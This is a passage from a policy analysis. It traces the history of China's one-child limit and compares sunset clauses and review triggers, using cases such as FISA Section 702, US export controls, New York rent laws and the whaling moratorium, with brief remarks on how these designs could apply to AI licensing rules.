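Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, reran Goodkind's projection. They found that it produced 400 million only if fertility had jumped from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980 and then followed the path of the sixteen countries. With Vietnam as the model and a jump to 4.13, the total fell to 245 million. If fertility had risen only a little above three, as Goodkind's own text suggested, the total would have been between 130 and 239 million. They also question Vietnam as a guide, since Chinese income per head was more than three times Vietnam's by 2015. Thailand had no compulsory birth control, and its fertility followed a path close to China's after the mid-1980s. Their most basic objection is that nobody was proposing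 to abolish birth planning in 1980. The realistic alternative to the one-child limit was the 1970s campaign, which already discouraged third births.

Goodkind has a point about the rebound. Rural fertility rose by almost a child per woman between 1980 and 1982 even with the limit in force, so it could well have risen further without the limit. But his total depends on national fertility jumping by 1.8 children per woman in a single year, which is hard to believe outside recovery from a famine. Wang and colleagues offer their lower figures as a check on his arithmetic and think no projection can settle the true number. On their figures, an effect of more than 100 million people is still quite possible, which is larger than some critics of the policy imply.

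Even a sound figure of 400 million would have been a poor reason to keep the limit in 2006, because it described the past, and the leaders needed to know how many couples would have a second child if they were free to. Goodkind thought reformers were wrong to attack the figure. He argued that this made sure officials would resist them, when they could have accepted it and warned that the effect would keep growing. He may be right about tactics, but reformers had already failed in 2004, two years before the minister published the figure.

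### Eight million people under a two-child rule

China had been testing a looser rule since the mid-1980s. In February 1984 Liang Zhongtang, a long-standing critic of the limit, proposed that rural couples be allowed to have two children if they married late and left a gap between births. Premier Zhao Ziyang and the Party's general secretary, Hu Yaobang, approved a trial, which started in July 1985 in Yicheng, a county in the northern province of Shanxi. Jiuquan in Gansu, Chengde in Hebei and Enshi in Hubei adopted similar rules around the same time. The four places together came to have more than eight million people. The officials in charge were not allowed to publicise the experiment, so most Chinese couples never learned of it.

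Zhao wanted to see results before going further. In December 1986 he told birth-planning officials that if the trials controlled population growth and suited people's wishes, "we should go ahead". The Party's published record of the speech leaves this passage out. Liang later found the full transcript in the Shanxi archives.

By 1987 the two-child pilots were competing with the 1.5-child rule to become the standard for the countryside. The timing was bad for the pilots because the large generation born in the 1960s was starting families, and statistics published that October showed a sharp rise in births. The commission attributed half of the rise to the size of that generation, 30 per cent to poor enforcement and 20 per cent to second-child exceptions. Peng Peiyun, who became head of the commission in January 1988, made the case for the pilots to the leadership on 31 March. She reported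 that they had worked well in Yicheng and in a district with a poor record in birth planning. The leaders refused to extend the pilots because, as Peng explained in May, they had no "assurance or confidence" that they could hold down population growth if every couple could have a second child. The commission then cut the number of authorised two-child pilots from 45 to 13.

The refusal was defensible in 1988. Jiuquan and Chengde required four years between births, so no couple who had a first child under the new rules there could yet have had a permitted second. Closing 32 of the pilots is harder to defend, because the leaders said they lacked evidence and then shut down most of the places producing it. Riley regards the commission as the main force behind the outcome. Peng points instead to the leaders above her, and she later became one of the pilots' most useful supporters. Zhao's fall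 from power during the Tiananmen protests of 1989 ended a plan to bring officials to Yicheng that November to compare the two rules.

Some of the 13 soon closed as well. Gu Baochang, a demographer who later led research on the pilots, told Riley that this happened when the official who had championed a pilot moved on, or when provincial leaders disliked having one county on different rules because they had to assess all the counties together. Jiuquan's officials kept their pilot by making a legal argument. They showed the province more than 30,000 contracts in which couples had promised to wait four years for a second child, and the province let the pilot continue on condition that the wait became five years.

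Gu's team studied the four surviving places in the mid-2000s. In Jiuquan, 108 boys were born for every 100 girls in 2000, compared with 119 in Gansu as a whole. In Yicheng in 2006, 36 per cent of families had one child, 55 per cent had two and fewer than 4 per cent had three or more. In Chengde, 41 per cent of women had stopped at one child, compared with 38 per cent in Handan, a similar area under the 1.5-child rule. Chengde also had fewer couples with three children than Handan. Four in five survey respondents in Enshi said they did not plan to have two children, mostly because of the cost or because they wanted a better life for their first child.

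The results weren't all good. Chengde's surplus of boys was larger than the average for Hebei, and the researchers traced most of it to six poor, mountainous areas where the preference for sons was strongest. Goodkind objected that Yicheng's birth rate, long below the average for Shanxi, had risen above it after 2000. Wang and colleagues replied that the figures he used show no trace of the famine and so can't be reliable.

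More generally, the studies call for some caution because the researchers wanted a national two-child rule and relied partly on local officials' records. The pilots that had lasted long enough to study were also the ones with the most committed officials, and a national rule would have had to work in places without them. Still, the studies covered about twenty years and four quite different regions, and they found no surge of births in any region. By then the commission had no better evidence to support its fear of a surge.

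### Two proposals and a missed date

Gu, Wang Feng, Zhang Erli and others began preparing a formal proposal in 2001. They submitted it in April 2004, with 18 signatures, to the commission and the State Council, and kept it out of the press to avoid seeming to challenge the government. It opened with the Open Letter's passage about thirty years. The signatories suggested that couples in which one partner was an only child be allowed two children from 2005, and that everyone be allowed two from 2010, when the thirty years ran out. They calculated that under this plan the population would never pass 1.4 billion.

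The commission had seen a draft in January. Within weeks it set up a research group, with some 300 experts, to plan population policy for the next five years. One of the group's three leaders was Song Jian, the missile scientist whose projections had helped win support for the limit in 1980. Wang Feng told Riley that Zhang Weiqing hoped to raise the commission's standing and, with it, his own. Wang is not a neutral witness to the minister's motives, but the choice of Song suggests that the commission wasn't looking for a new answer. The proposal also reached the top of government. According to Wang, President Hu Jintao asked whether there were other opinions, and Premier Wen Jiabao said that a government could not accomplish such a thing in one term.

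At a conference near Beijing in June 2005, the scholars made a smaller request, to add new pilot areas a few at a time. Gu remembers the officials replying that China had low fertility because it had a strict policy, and that if they loosened it, births would rebound and the country would fall into chaos. More pilots would have tested that belief at little risk, but the commission rejected the proposal. In 2007 the government declared that the policy would stay unchanged for the foreseeable future.

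A second proposal followed in January 2009, this time with 26 signatures and plenty of publicity. Its signatories again cited the promise of 1980. They now also had the pilots' results and a survey from Jiangsu, where many rural couples had become eligible for a second child but few wanted one. They recommended loosening the limit in the cities first. People involved recalled a slightly warmer reception than in 2004, but the policy did not change.

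The Open Letter's thirty years ended on 25 September 2010, and the limit stayed in force. Riley examined eight dates between 1984 and 2015 as possible turning points in the policy, and 2010 isn't one of them. The letter hadn't made anyone responsible for deciding whether to change the policy, so no leader had to refuse a change or explain a refusal. By then the scholars had turned to newspapers in China and abroad, hoping public opinion would bring about the change that two proposals had not.

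### From one child to three

Xi Jinping became Party leader in November 2012. In March 2013 the new government merged the commission into the health ministry. Wang Feng heard from several people that the commission's minister had told staff two weeks earlier that this would not happen. In the same reorganization, which Kaufman called "the beginning of the end", the government gave the power to plan population policy to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, whose staff had no stake in birth control.

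That November the Party announced that couples could have two children if either partner was an only child. This was the first step of the 2004 proposal, and it came eight years later than the signatories had wanted. Riley, however, found no sign that they had influenced the decision. Wang Pei'an, a deputy head of the merged ministry, said that allowing everyone a second child at once would cause a spike in births and strain public services.

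Officials had expected one to two million extra births a year, but the spike never came. By the end of September 2014 only a little over 800,000 couples had applied for permission, the CECC reported. Early counts put applications at under 15 per cent of eligible couples, and by late 2015 Xi gave the figure as 1.69 million out of 11 million, or 15.4 per cent. Applications were low partly because some provinces didn't change their regulations until the middle of 2014. The relaxation also applied mostly to city couples, who faced high costs and were already having few children.

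In December 2014 Peng Peiyun, 85 and long retired, urged Gu and his colleagues to write a third proposal, and she made sure the leaders received it. Riley's interviewees said that Xi wrote a page of supportive comments and ordered more research. Teams from Xinhua, the state news agency, which also does research for the Party, visited places with two-child rules and reported favourably. A health ministry group that had been separately studying the response to the 2013 relaxation also concluded that a general two-child rule was safe. In February 2015 Wang Pei'an was still talking of a change within the next five-year plan, which ran to 2020. The Party announced the general two-child rule in October 2015, and it took effect on 1 January 2016.

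China continued to limit births after the one-child limit ended. A third child still broke the rules in most cases until 31 May 2021, when the Politburo announced that couples could have three. In August the legislature wrote the three-child limit into law and abolished the fines. The constitutional duty to practise birth planning remains.

### Which explanation fits the dates

If evidence had decided the matter, the limit should have ended at least five years earlier, because fertility had been below replacement level since the early 1990s and the results of the pilots had been published by 2009. The weak response to the 2013 relaxation was new evidence, because it tested nationwide whether births would rebound as feared. It helps explain why the general two-child rule followed so quickly, but not why the 2013 relaxation happened.

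Local incentives explain the timing of the policy changes poorly. In 2014 local governments were still collecting fines and the veto still threatened officials' careers, yet the leadership changed the policy twice in two years. The legal texts explain the timing no better, since they were as strong in 2013 as in 2004.

The economy is a better explanation for the end of the limit. In 1980 the leaders wanted fewer births so that income per person would rise, but by 2013 they were worried that a shortage of workers would slow growth. When the Party announced the 2013 relaxation, Wang Pei'an cited the shrinking workforce, along with ageing and the surplus of boys. The participants in the 1980 meetings had said that the government could relax the limit once the number of workers fell, so in a loose sense it ended as they had forecast. But a child born in 2016 won't start work until the 2030s,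 so preventing a shortage of workers required the government to act long before it arrived. The signatories of the 2004 proposal had warned of this.

That leaves the merger and the change of leaders. The merger is the most persuasive of the administrative explanations because it came eight months before the first relaxation and took the policy away from the one agency whose existence depended on it. But the merger and the change of leaders came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and the new leaders decided on the merger. The events of 2004 suggest that the leaders mattered more. Hu and Wen had the proposal and could have overruled the commission, as Xi later did, but they asked for other opinions, which the commission was ready to supply.

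## Sunset clauses: laws that end unless renewed

China's leaders kept the one-child limit in 2004, and again in 2010 when the Open Letter's thirty years ran out, by leaving it unchanged. Under a sunset clause, a law ends unless its supporters act to renew it.

In 1789, the first US Congress debated whether its law on import duties should expire, as James Madison wanted. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Madison's side won, according to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the first systematic study of laws that expire.

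### Who can block a renewal

Gerry's point can be illustrated with a nine-member chamber that passes bills with five votes. A president can veto a bill, and six votes can override the veto. Five members want to keep a control, but the other four and the president want to end it.

If the control is in a permanent law, its opponents have to pass a repeal. They have only four votes, so the control stays. If the law has a sunset clause, the supporters have to pass a renewal. They win by five votes to four, but the president vetoes the bill and they are one vote short of an override, so the control ends. Everyone holds the same opinion in both cases, but the president, who could not have repealed the control, can end it by vetoing its renewal.

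The table shows how many supporters a control needs in this chamber.

| President's view | To survive in a permanent law | To survive past a sunset date |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Against | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

A sunset clause matters when support for a control is middling, not when nearly everyone wants the control or nearly everyone has given up on it. In the United States that middle range is wide, because the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on a bill, so 41 senators can block either a repeal or a renewal. A control with 50 supporters in the Senate would be safe from repeal but could easily lapse at its sunset date.

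The chance of renewal also depends on what the law would be without it. Oh (2015), in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, identifies the people whose preferences usually decide renewal in Washington, including the 60th senator, the president and the median member of the House majority. Oh estimates the odds of renewal from the votes on the original law and changes since then in who holds these positions. The paper's main insight is that renewal depends on whether these people can accept the permanent law that would apply after expiry. In the nine-member chamber, expiry meant no control at all. If expiry brought back an older and much stricter rule, the president might well sign the renewal. If expiry left most of the control in place, some of its supporters might not bother to fight for renewal.

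A sunset clause works only if someone outside the government's control can refuse to renew the law. In China in 2010, nobody outside the leadership could have stopped a renewal, so a sunset clause would probably have made the leaders announce their decision but not change it.

### What temporary laws do well and badly

The oldest American argument for temporary laws concerns the army. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 26 that this would make Congress debate the need for an army at least every two years and give the opposition a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen finds the argument plausible but unproven. A later Congress might repeal a clearly harmful law even if it had no end date, and legislators may look less carefully at a temporary bill.

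Gersen's own case is mainly that legislators who decide again after some years know more than they did the first time, so they are more likely to choose well. The gain is largest where the first decision was close to a guess. Where the first decision was probably right, a second vote takes effort, adds little knowledge and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. Gersen accepts that a law that is hard to change may be better in that case. People who want some AI controls to be permanent can use the same argument if they can say which rules they are already confident about.

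Fear is another reason to prefer a temporary law. People tend to overestimate risks that are new, vivid or recent, and they press legislators to act while the fear is fresh. Some scholars have recommended slow procedures that let the fear fade. Gersen doubts that politicians will wait, and thinks that sometimes they shouldn't, because the public may have underestimated the danger before the event that frightened it. A temporary law lets legislators act at once and put off the long-term commitment until people are calmer.

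Expiry dates can also make lobbyists more honest. An industry often knows more than the legislators who regulate it and has reason to hide what would hurt its position. If it misleads them before the first vote, they can punish it at renewal. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors pay a start-up in stages and can walk away between them. The comparison suits frontier AI fairly well, since developers know far more about their models than any legislature does. But the threat of punishment works only if legislators find out they were misled.

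A temporary law is also worth less to an industry that benefits from it. Suppose a rule brings an industry a benefit *v* every year, and the industry values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the previous year's. A permanent rule is then worth *v*/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.95, a permanent rule is worth 20*v* and one that ends after ten years is worth about 8*v*, so an industry that expected no renewal should spend less than half as much to get the temporary rule. This is relevant to licensing, which could protect established companies from newcomers. Gersen points out, however, that legislators might gain more from a series of short deals than from a single long one.

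Gersen shows that whether a temporary law takes more political effort to pass and renew than a permanent law takes to pass depends on the length of its term, though critics often assume it always takes more. Suppose a permanent law takes 10 units of effort, a temporary version takes 6 now and 6 more at renewal, and legislators discount future effort by 5 per cent a year. After a three-year term, the renewal counts as 6 × 0.95³, or 5.1 units, and the total of 11.1 is more than 10. After a ten-year term, it counts as 6 × 0.95¹⁰, or 3.6 units, and the total of 9.6 is less.

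Opponents also have little reason to attack a law that will soon expire. A sunset clause could raise or lower the overall burden, but it always puts more of it on the legislators in office when the law expires.

Citizens and businesses respond to a law according to how long they expect it to last, Oh notes, and a sunset date makes that harder to judge. A developer that thinks a licensing rule is about to lapse may postpone a training run until the rule has gone.

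### How often a sunset date ends something

Some laws with end dates have expired on schedule, while others have been renewed for decades. Early American legislatures passed riot acts for terms of one to three years and, except in Connecticut, let them expire. Congress renewed the independent counsel law, which provided outside prosecutors for cases involving senior officials, several times before letting it expire. But Japan kept its "temporary" textile industry laws in force for twenty years, and Congress has repeatedly extended a package of temporary tax provisions, the "extenders", since the late 1970s. Gersen collected these cases to show how varied temporary laws are, so they can't be used to estimate how often such laws are renewed.

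US states came closest to a general test of sunset clauses. Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and half the states soon had some version of one. Typically, an agency would close on a set date unless the legislature reviewed and renewed it. The reviews took a lot of work from agencies and committees, and enthusiasm faded quickly. In 1982 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote that the states had abolished "only trivial regulations", most of which they would probably have repealed without a sunset law. But a study of Tennessee in 1984 found that its sunset law led legislators to review agencies more often.

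A small number of closures may mean that reviewers gave in to the agencies, or that most of the agencies were worth keeping. A better test would compare states with and without sunset laws on an outcome people care about.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Jones and Quandt, 2025), published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*, uses roughly sixty years of state data to compare income per head in states that adopted sunset laws with income in similar states that had not. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, adopting a sunset law was associated, on average, with a rise of about 27 per cent in real GDP per head, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. The gains tended to taper off after about five years. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a policy institute, and Jones works for a company, Vulcan Technologies.

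An effect of 27 per cent in ten years would mean about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, more than the usual long-run growth rate of American income per head. It is hard to see how reviewing state agencies could raise growth that much. Many states adopted these laws at about the same time, so the estimate may include the effects of other things that set those states apart in the late 1970s, such as the oil boom in some of them. In the study's own checks, the average effect became much smaller when states without a close match were excluded, and some groups of states showed smaller or even negative effects.

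The differences between designs are more useful than the headline figure. Most states put end dates on agencies, and their gains came mainly in the first rounds of review. Jones and Quandt suggest that the early reviews removed a backlog of weak agencies, and that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass them. Four states put end dates on the regulations themselves. Tennessee stood out, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person, but four states are too few to support a firm conclusion. Quandt concludes that a sunset works only if legislators have to vote for renewal and might actually refuse.

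Even a reliable effect on GDP would be little help in judging a safety control, because much of the control's benefit is the accidents it prevents. Individual laws are a better guide, and some of the most contested have reached their end dates.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale to civilians of certain semi-automatic guns, with a clause that ended the ban after ten years. Supporters proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress let it lapse in September 2004.

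The Senate's votes in 2004 fit the nine-member example well. In March it voted 52 to 47 to add a ten-year extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The gun makers' allies then turned against their own bill, and the Senate defeated it, along with the extension, by 90 votes to 8. A Senate with 52 votes for extending the ban would hardly have repealed it, so without the sunset clause the ban would almost certainly have outlasted 2004.

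Supporters of the ban can reasonably call this a defect, because the clause let a minority of senators, with help from the House, end a rule that most of the Senate wanted to keep. Opponents can reply, also accurately, that Congress had passed the rule only as a ten-year measure, so it needed enough support to pass again. The case shows that a sunset can end a rule without any majority vote against it, which is a reason against using sunsets for controls that need to survive changes in political mood.

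### Surveillance under Section 702

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress put end dates on many of the new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. When those dates arrived in late 2005, Congress briefly extended the powers, and in March 2006 it renewed most of them.

Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approves a certification that sets the rules for the next twelve months.

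At the 2024 renewal, supporters of the program could point to 56 changes that answered its critics, CyberScoop reported. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches into the law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI reported that its searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal deadline may have encouraged the FBI to tighten its procedures, though it did so before Congress made them law. Privacy advocates still wanted a warrant requirement, which Congress did not add.

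In 2026 Congress could not agree on a longer renewal of Section 702, so it extended the law unchanged for short periods, once for only ten days. In April the House advanced a three-year renewal, but the bill failed in a Senate procedural vote on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Some Republicans opposed it because it lacked a warrant requirement, while Democrats objected mainly to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting head of the intelligence services, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). On 12 June Section 702 expired for the first time since 2008.

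Collection continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law kept existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates, along with the legal protection for companies that obey them. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that date, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The surveillance court upheld similar wording in an earlier law in 2008, so Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, slightly overstated the case when he warned that nobody had tested the 2008 law's arrangement in court.

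Congress lost its sense of urgency because collection continued. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that about 65 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702, but a month after the lapse, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no rush to act. Oh's argument explains this well, since expiry left nearly the whole program in place in the short run and many supporters of renewal could therefore put up with it. By early December Congress had still not renewed the law, although the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general had written in November to ask for it.

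Civil liberties groups have used the continuing certification to make opposite arguments. In 2024 the ACLU attacked the government for using a secret court to prolong the program, since surveillance could then continue even if Congress refused to renew the law. In 2026 the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed to the same arrangement to reassure members of Congress that they could let the law lapse without cutting off intelligence. Both arguments are correct, because a gradual ending makes it safer to refuse renewal but also means the refusal changes very little for up to a year.

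### Export controls without a statute

American export controls are the longest test of what happens when a law lapses. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the government require licences for exporting "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress repeatedly failed to renew the Act before its end date. In August 1994 it expired while members disagreed over how strict a replacement should be.

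The controls stayed in force after the Export Administration Act expired. President Clinton signed Executive Order 12924, which declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows a president to regulate foreign commerce during a declared emergency. The order cited the expiry as part of the emergency and described unrestricted foreign access to American goods and technology as a threat to national security. Exporters continued to apply for the same licences.

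Congress revived the Act in November 2000, but only until August 2001. In September 2001 the Senate passed a long-term replacement by 85 votes to 14, but the House never passed it. By then President Bush had declared a new emergency in Executive Order 13222, which he and his successors renewed every year. In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which set no end date for the controls. The old Act had been in force for about nine months of the twenty-four years from 1994 to 2018.

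The sunset clause here had almost the opposite of its intended effect. The licensing system outlasted its statute by decades, and power over it moved from Congress to the president. The emergency had its own annual end date, but the president could extend it by notice, without a vote in Congress. The government also lost some of its enforcement powers, because the emergency law at first carried lower maximum fines than the lapsed Act. Defenders can point out that the controls protected national security and that the emergency law prevented a dangerous gap. But the emergency law also allowed Congress to go on disagreeing with little consequence.

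Some legislators wanted a similar remedy in 2026. Six days before Section 702 expired, the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees wrote to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking for a draft executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap the lapse might leave. Drafters of a sunset clause for an AI control therefore have to consider which other powers the government could use after the control expires. If a president could reimpose a licence requirement through an emergency declaration, the clause would need to forbid this, or at least limit it to a few months.

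### Objections to end dates

Many people doubt sunset clauses because they expect legislators to renew everything, and the tax extenders and the later years of the state agency reviews support that expectation. But Congress changed Section 702 in 2024 and refused to extend it in 2026. Renewals seem to become routine when nobody influential objects to the law. A permanent law would have survived then too, so the harm is mostly wasted effort. The objection is stronger for technical rules that few people pay attention to, where an industry may be the only group watching when the renewal comes up.

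Deadlines also give people something to bargain with. Five days after Section 702 expired, Trump announced that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill, the SAVE America Act. The Democrats' demand over Pulte was more relevant, since he would have overseen the surveillance, but it didn't concern the wording of the law either. A legislature can reduce this kind of bargaining by guaranteeing a separate vote on renewal. Party leaders then couldn't bury a renewal or tie it to another bill, though a president could still threaten a veto. In 1979 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed something similar for federal agencies, under which each house would have to vote on the president's recommendations if the committees didn't act on them within a year.

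The timing of a deadline can also favour one side. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that, after the November 2026 elections, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees pushed to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrived. Privacy advocates wanted to wait because they expected the new members to be more sympathetic to a warrant requirement. A deadline well away from an election would give both sides less to gain from rushing or stalling.

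A more serious worry is that a control could lapse just when people need it most. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, did not consider the Section 702 lapse a "horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid. One answer is a transition period like the one in the 2008 law, but this would work less well for AI licences. Companies that already held a licence could remain bound by its conditions until it ran out, but a company without one would be free to train a model on the day the law expired. An AI law would need to extend the licence requirement itself for a limited time, and legislators would then feel less pressure to decide, as happened with Section 702.

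Finally, an end date can help a harsh law pass. Gersen notes some anecdotal evidence that a law is harder to stop when it is temporary. In 1798 Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and set it to expire in March 1801. It expired on time, but by then the government had prosecuted newspaper editors under it. Those prosecutions count against the sunset clause if Congress would have rejected the Act without one, but not if it would have passed a permanent version instead.

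## Review triggers: conditions that force a decision

A sunset clause ends a control on a date that legislators have to guess in advance. The Central Committee guessed thirty years, but China's fertility fell below replacement level in little more than ten. A review trigger instead forces a decision when a specified condition is met.

### The five parts of a trigger

New York State's 1974 rent law lets a city, town or village limit rents in some older apartment buildings during a "housing emergency". The statute, *Local determination of emergency; end of emergency* (New York State Senate, 1974), contains most of what a trigger needs.

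- The measure is the vacancy rate, the share of rental apartments that are empty and available to rent.
- The level is 5 per cent. A local council can declare an emergency only if the rate is no higher than that.
- The measurer is the local government itself, or someone it appoints.
- The period is the interval between surveys. The state law doesn't fix one, but New York City has surveyed its housing about every three years since 1965.
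- The consequence is that the council must declare the emergency over once the rate passes 5 per cent, which ends the rent limits.

Review triggers can have stronger or weaker consequences. If the control ends automatically, its supporters have to pass it again. If the law requires a vote, they can keep it, but they have to do so publicly. If the law requires only a report, legislators can ignore it.

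A sunset clause can end a control while the danger is still growing. A review trigger avoids that, but the control stays in place indefinitely if the condition is never met or never measured. A promise to review is weaker than either, because a government can do nothing without breaking a rule.

### What a trigger would have done in China

The Open Letter gave a period of thirty years and left out the other four parts. Its condition was that population pressure should have eased, but whether it had would have depended on the measure used. In the early 1990s fertility was at or below replacement level, but the population was still growing by more than ten million a year because the boom generation was having its children.

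Suppose the letter had required the Central Committee, after five consecutive years of fertility below 2.1, to decide publicly whether to continue the limit. A 1992 national survey by the birth-planning commission put the rate at 1.65 for 1991 and 1.52 for 1992, and later figures stayed near 1.5. By those figures, the fifth year was 1995, twenty years before the leadership announced the two-child rule.

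But few people believed the survey. Zeng (1996), in *Is fertility in China in 1991–92 far below replacement level?*, argued that the low rates were false and that the true rate was probably between 2.1 and 2.2. Officials were under heavy pressure to meet birth targets, the questionnaire was badly designed, and the interviewers included family planning workers, from whom parents had reason to hide an unauthorised child.

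The planners' own figures also made the survey hard to believe. Policy fertility was 1.64 in 1990, but Gu and colleagues describe how the planners set a target of 2.0 for 2000, partly because actual fertility was well above the policy level. The 1992 survey put fertility below both figures. If it was right, couples were already having fewer children than the rules allowed, eight years before the planners expected to reach even 2.0.

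The date on which the trigger fired would therefore have depended on whose figures the leaders accepted.

| Figures accepted | First year below 2.1 | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| The 1992 survey as reported | 1991 | 1995 |
| Zeng's correction for 1991–92 | 1993 at the earliest | 1997 at the earliest |
| None until the government conceded the point in March 2000 | 2000 | 2004 |

By the end of the 1990s, under-reporting could no longer explain the whole gap between recorded fertility and the replacement rate of 2.1. One Chinese estimate put fertility at 1.69 if officials were missing 10 per cent of births and about 1.8 if they were missing 15 per cent. Both figures imply a recorded rate of about 1.52. For true fertility to have been 2.1, officials would have had to miss more than a quarter of all births (1 − 1.52/2.1 = 0.28). Demographers also estimated fertility without using birth reports,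 from the changes in each age group between the 1990 and 2000 censuses, and again got a rate well below replacement. The exact level stayed in dispute, and Gu and Cai were still reviewing the difficulties of estimating it in a paper for a United Nations expert meeting in December 2009 (Gu and Cai 2011).

Even the slowest trigger in the table would have forced a decision eleven years before the limit ended. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao, who left the limit alone when scholars proposed a change in 2004, would have made that decision, and they might well have voted to keep it. But they would have had to refuse publicly and give reasons, which reformers could then have attacked.

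A harder problem is that the limit affected fertility, the measure used to judge whether it was still needed. Low fertility could mean that couples no longer wanted many children or that the limit was stopping them, and the commission always chose the second explanation. Births in the two-child pilot counties were better evidence, since couples there were free to have a second child. A trigger based on the pilots would have tested whether fertility stayed low without the one-child limit, but the commission had closed most of them by 1990.

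### Rent limits and the 5 per cent line

New York City's rent trigger has never fired. The vacancy rate has not risen above 5 per cent since the city's official emergency began in 1943, according to the economist Jason Barr (2025). It was 4.54 per cent in 2021 and fell to 1.4 per cent in 2023, according to the city housing department's announcement *New York City's Vacancy Rate Reaches Historic Low of 1.4 Percent* (HPD, 2024). The City Council then voted to extend the law until 1 April 2027, Barr reports. The law covers about 1 million of the city's 2.3 million rental apartments (Frank, 2026, *Judge Who Saved Mamdani's Rent Freeze Rebukes 'Reckless' Campaign Promise*).

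The city therefore has a sunset date every three years and a condition for renewal. The state legislature once put end dates on the wider system too, but made it permanent in 2019.

Critics can fairly doubt that something lasting eighty years is an emergency. Defenders can answer that apartments have been scarce for all eighty years, so the reason for the limits never went away. Either way, rent limits probably hold the vacancy rate down a little, because tenants who pay less than the market rent are slower to move out. As in China, the control affects the measure used to decide when it should end.

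Kingston, a small city in the Hudson Valley, is a better test because its vacancy rate did fall below the threshold. The City of Kingston (2025) gives the rate as 5.8 per cent in 2019 and 1.57 per cent in 2022, when the council declared an emergency covering about 1,200 apartments. Landlords sued, and their own survey found 6.2 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the city counted buildings as full when their owners hadn't replied. *Kingston's housing survey shakes up rent control debate* (2025), an opinion column in the property trade publication The Real Deal, called this method rigged. New York's highest court upheld the declaration in June 2025 and held that a city's evidence "need not be unimpeachable".

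State law now requires cities to count owners who don't respond to a vacancy survey as having no vacancies, though it also lets cities fine an owner who refuses to take part up to $500. In a city with 1,000 eligible apartments, owners might answer for 600 and report 42 vacancies. The vacancy rate among those 600 would be 7 per cent, which would end the emergency, but counting the other 400 as full would lower the rate to 4.2 per cent and the emergency would continue. The rule gives landlords a good reason to reply, but it also means that missing data always favours keeping the control.

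In 2025 Kingston's housing office surveyed again, following up a sample of owners more closely, and found a vacancy rate of 7.04 per cent in the buildings the law covered. The law required the council to declare the emergency over. Instead the council passed a resolution citing a citywide rate of 4.55 per cent. That figure came from a consultant who had looked at nine properties; the city's own study had not calculated a citywide rate. Mayor Steve Noble vetoed the resolution, and in January 2026 the council unanimously overrode the veto (Walter-Warner (2026), in *Kingston council overrides mayor's rent stabilization veto*).

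The council's argument was poor, but its worry was reasonable. Exemptions had reduced the covered stock to fewer than 1,000 apartments, so the difference between a 5 and a 7 per cent vacancy rate was about twenty homes, and a few landlords could move the rate across the threshold. Still, the law already allowed the council to accept the survey result and keep some protection. Older buildings with 22 or more units had a vacancy rate of only 3.7 per cent, and Noble supported keeping the limits for those buildings alone. The council could avoid the trigger because it could choose a new measure after seeing the result and only a lawsuit could stop it.

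### The whaling review of 1990

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted in 1982 to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause committed the IWC to assess the effects "by 1990 at the latest" and to "consider modification of this provision" (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010). The deadline required a review, but the IWC then only had to consider a change.

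The IWC's scientists spent over eight years working out a cautious method for setting catch limits where whales were plentiful, and the IWC accepted it. But its members had also agreed that commercial whaling could not resume until an inspection scheme was in place. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, they started negotiating the scheme in 1994 and argued over observers, DNA registers of whale meat and who should pay. In 2005 Japan proposed a package that would have lifted the moratorium. It got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, short of the 39 needed for a three-quarters majority. A year later the working group reported an impasse.

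The moratorium is still in force. At the IWC's 2026 meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling, but it was dropped on the last day (Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

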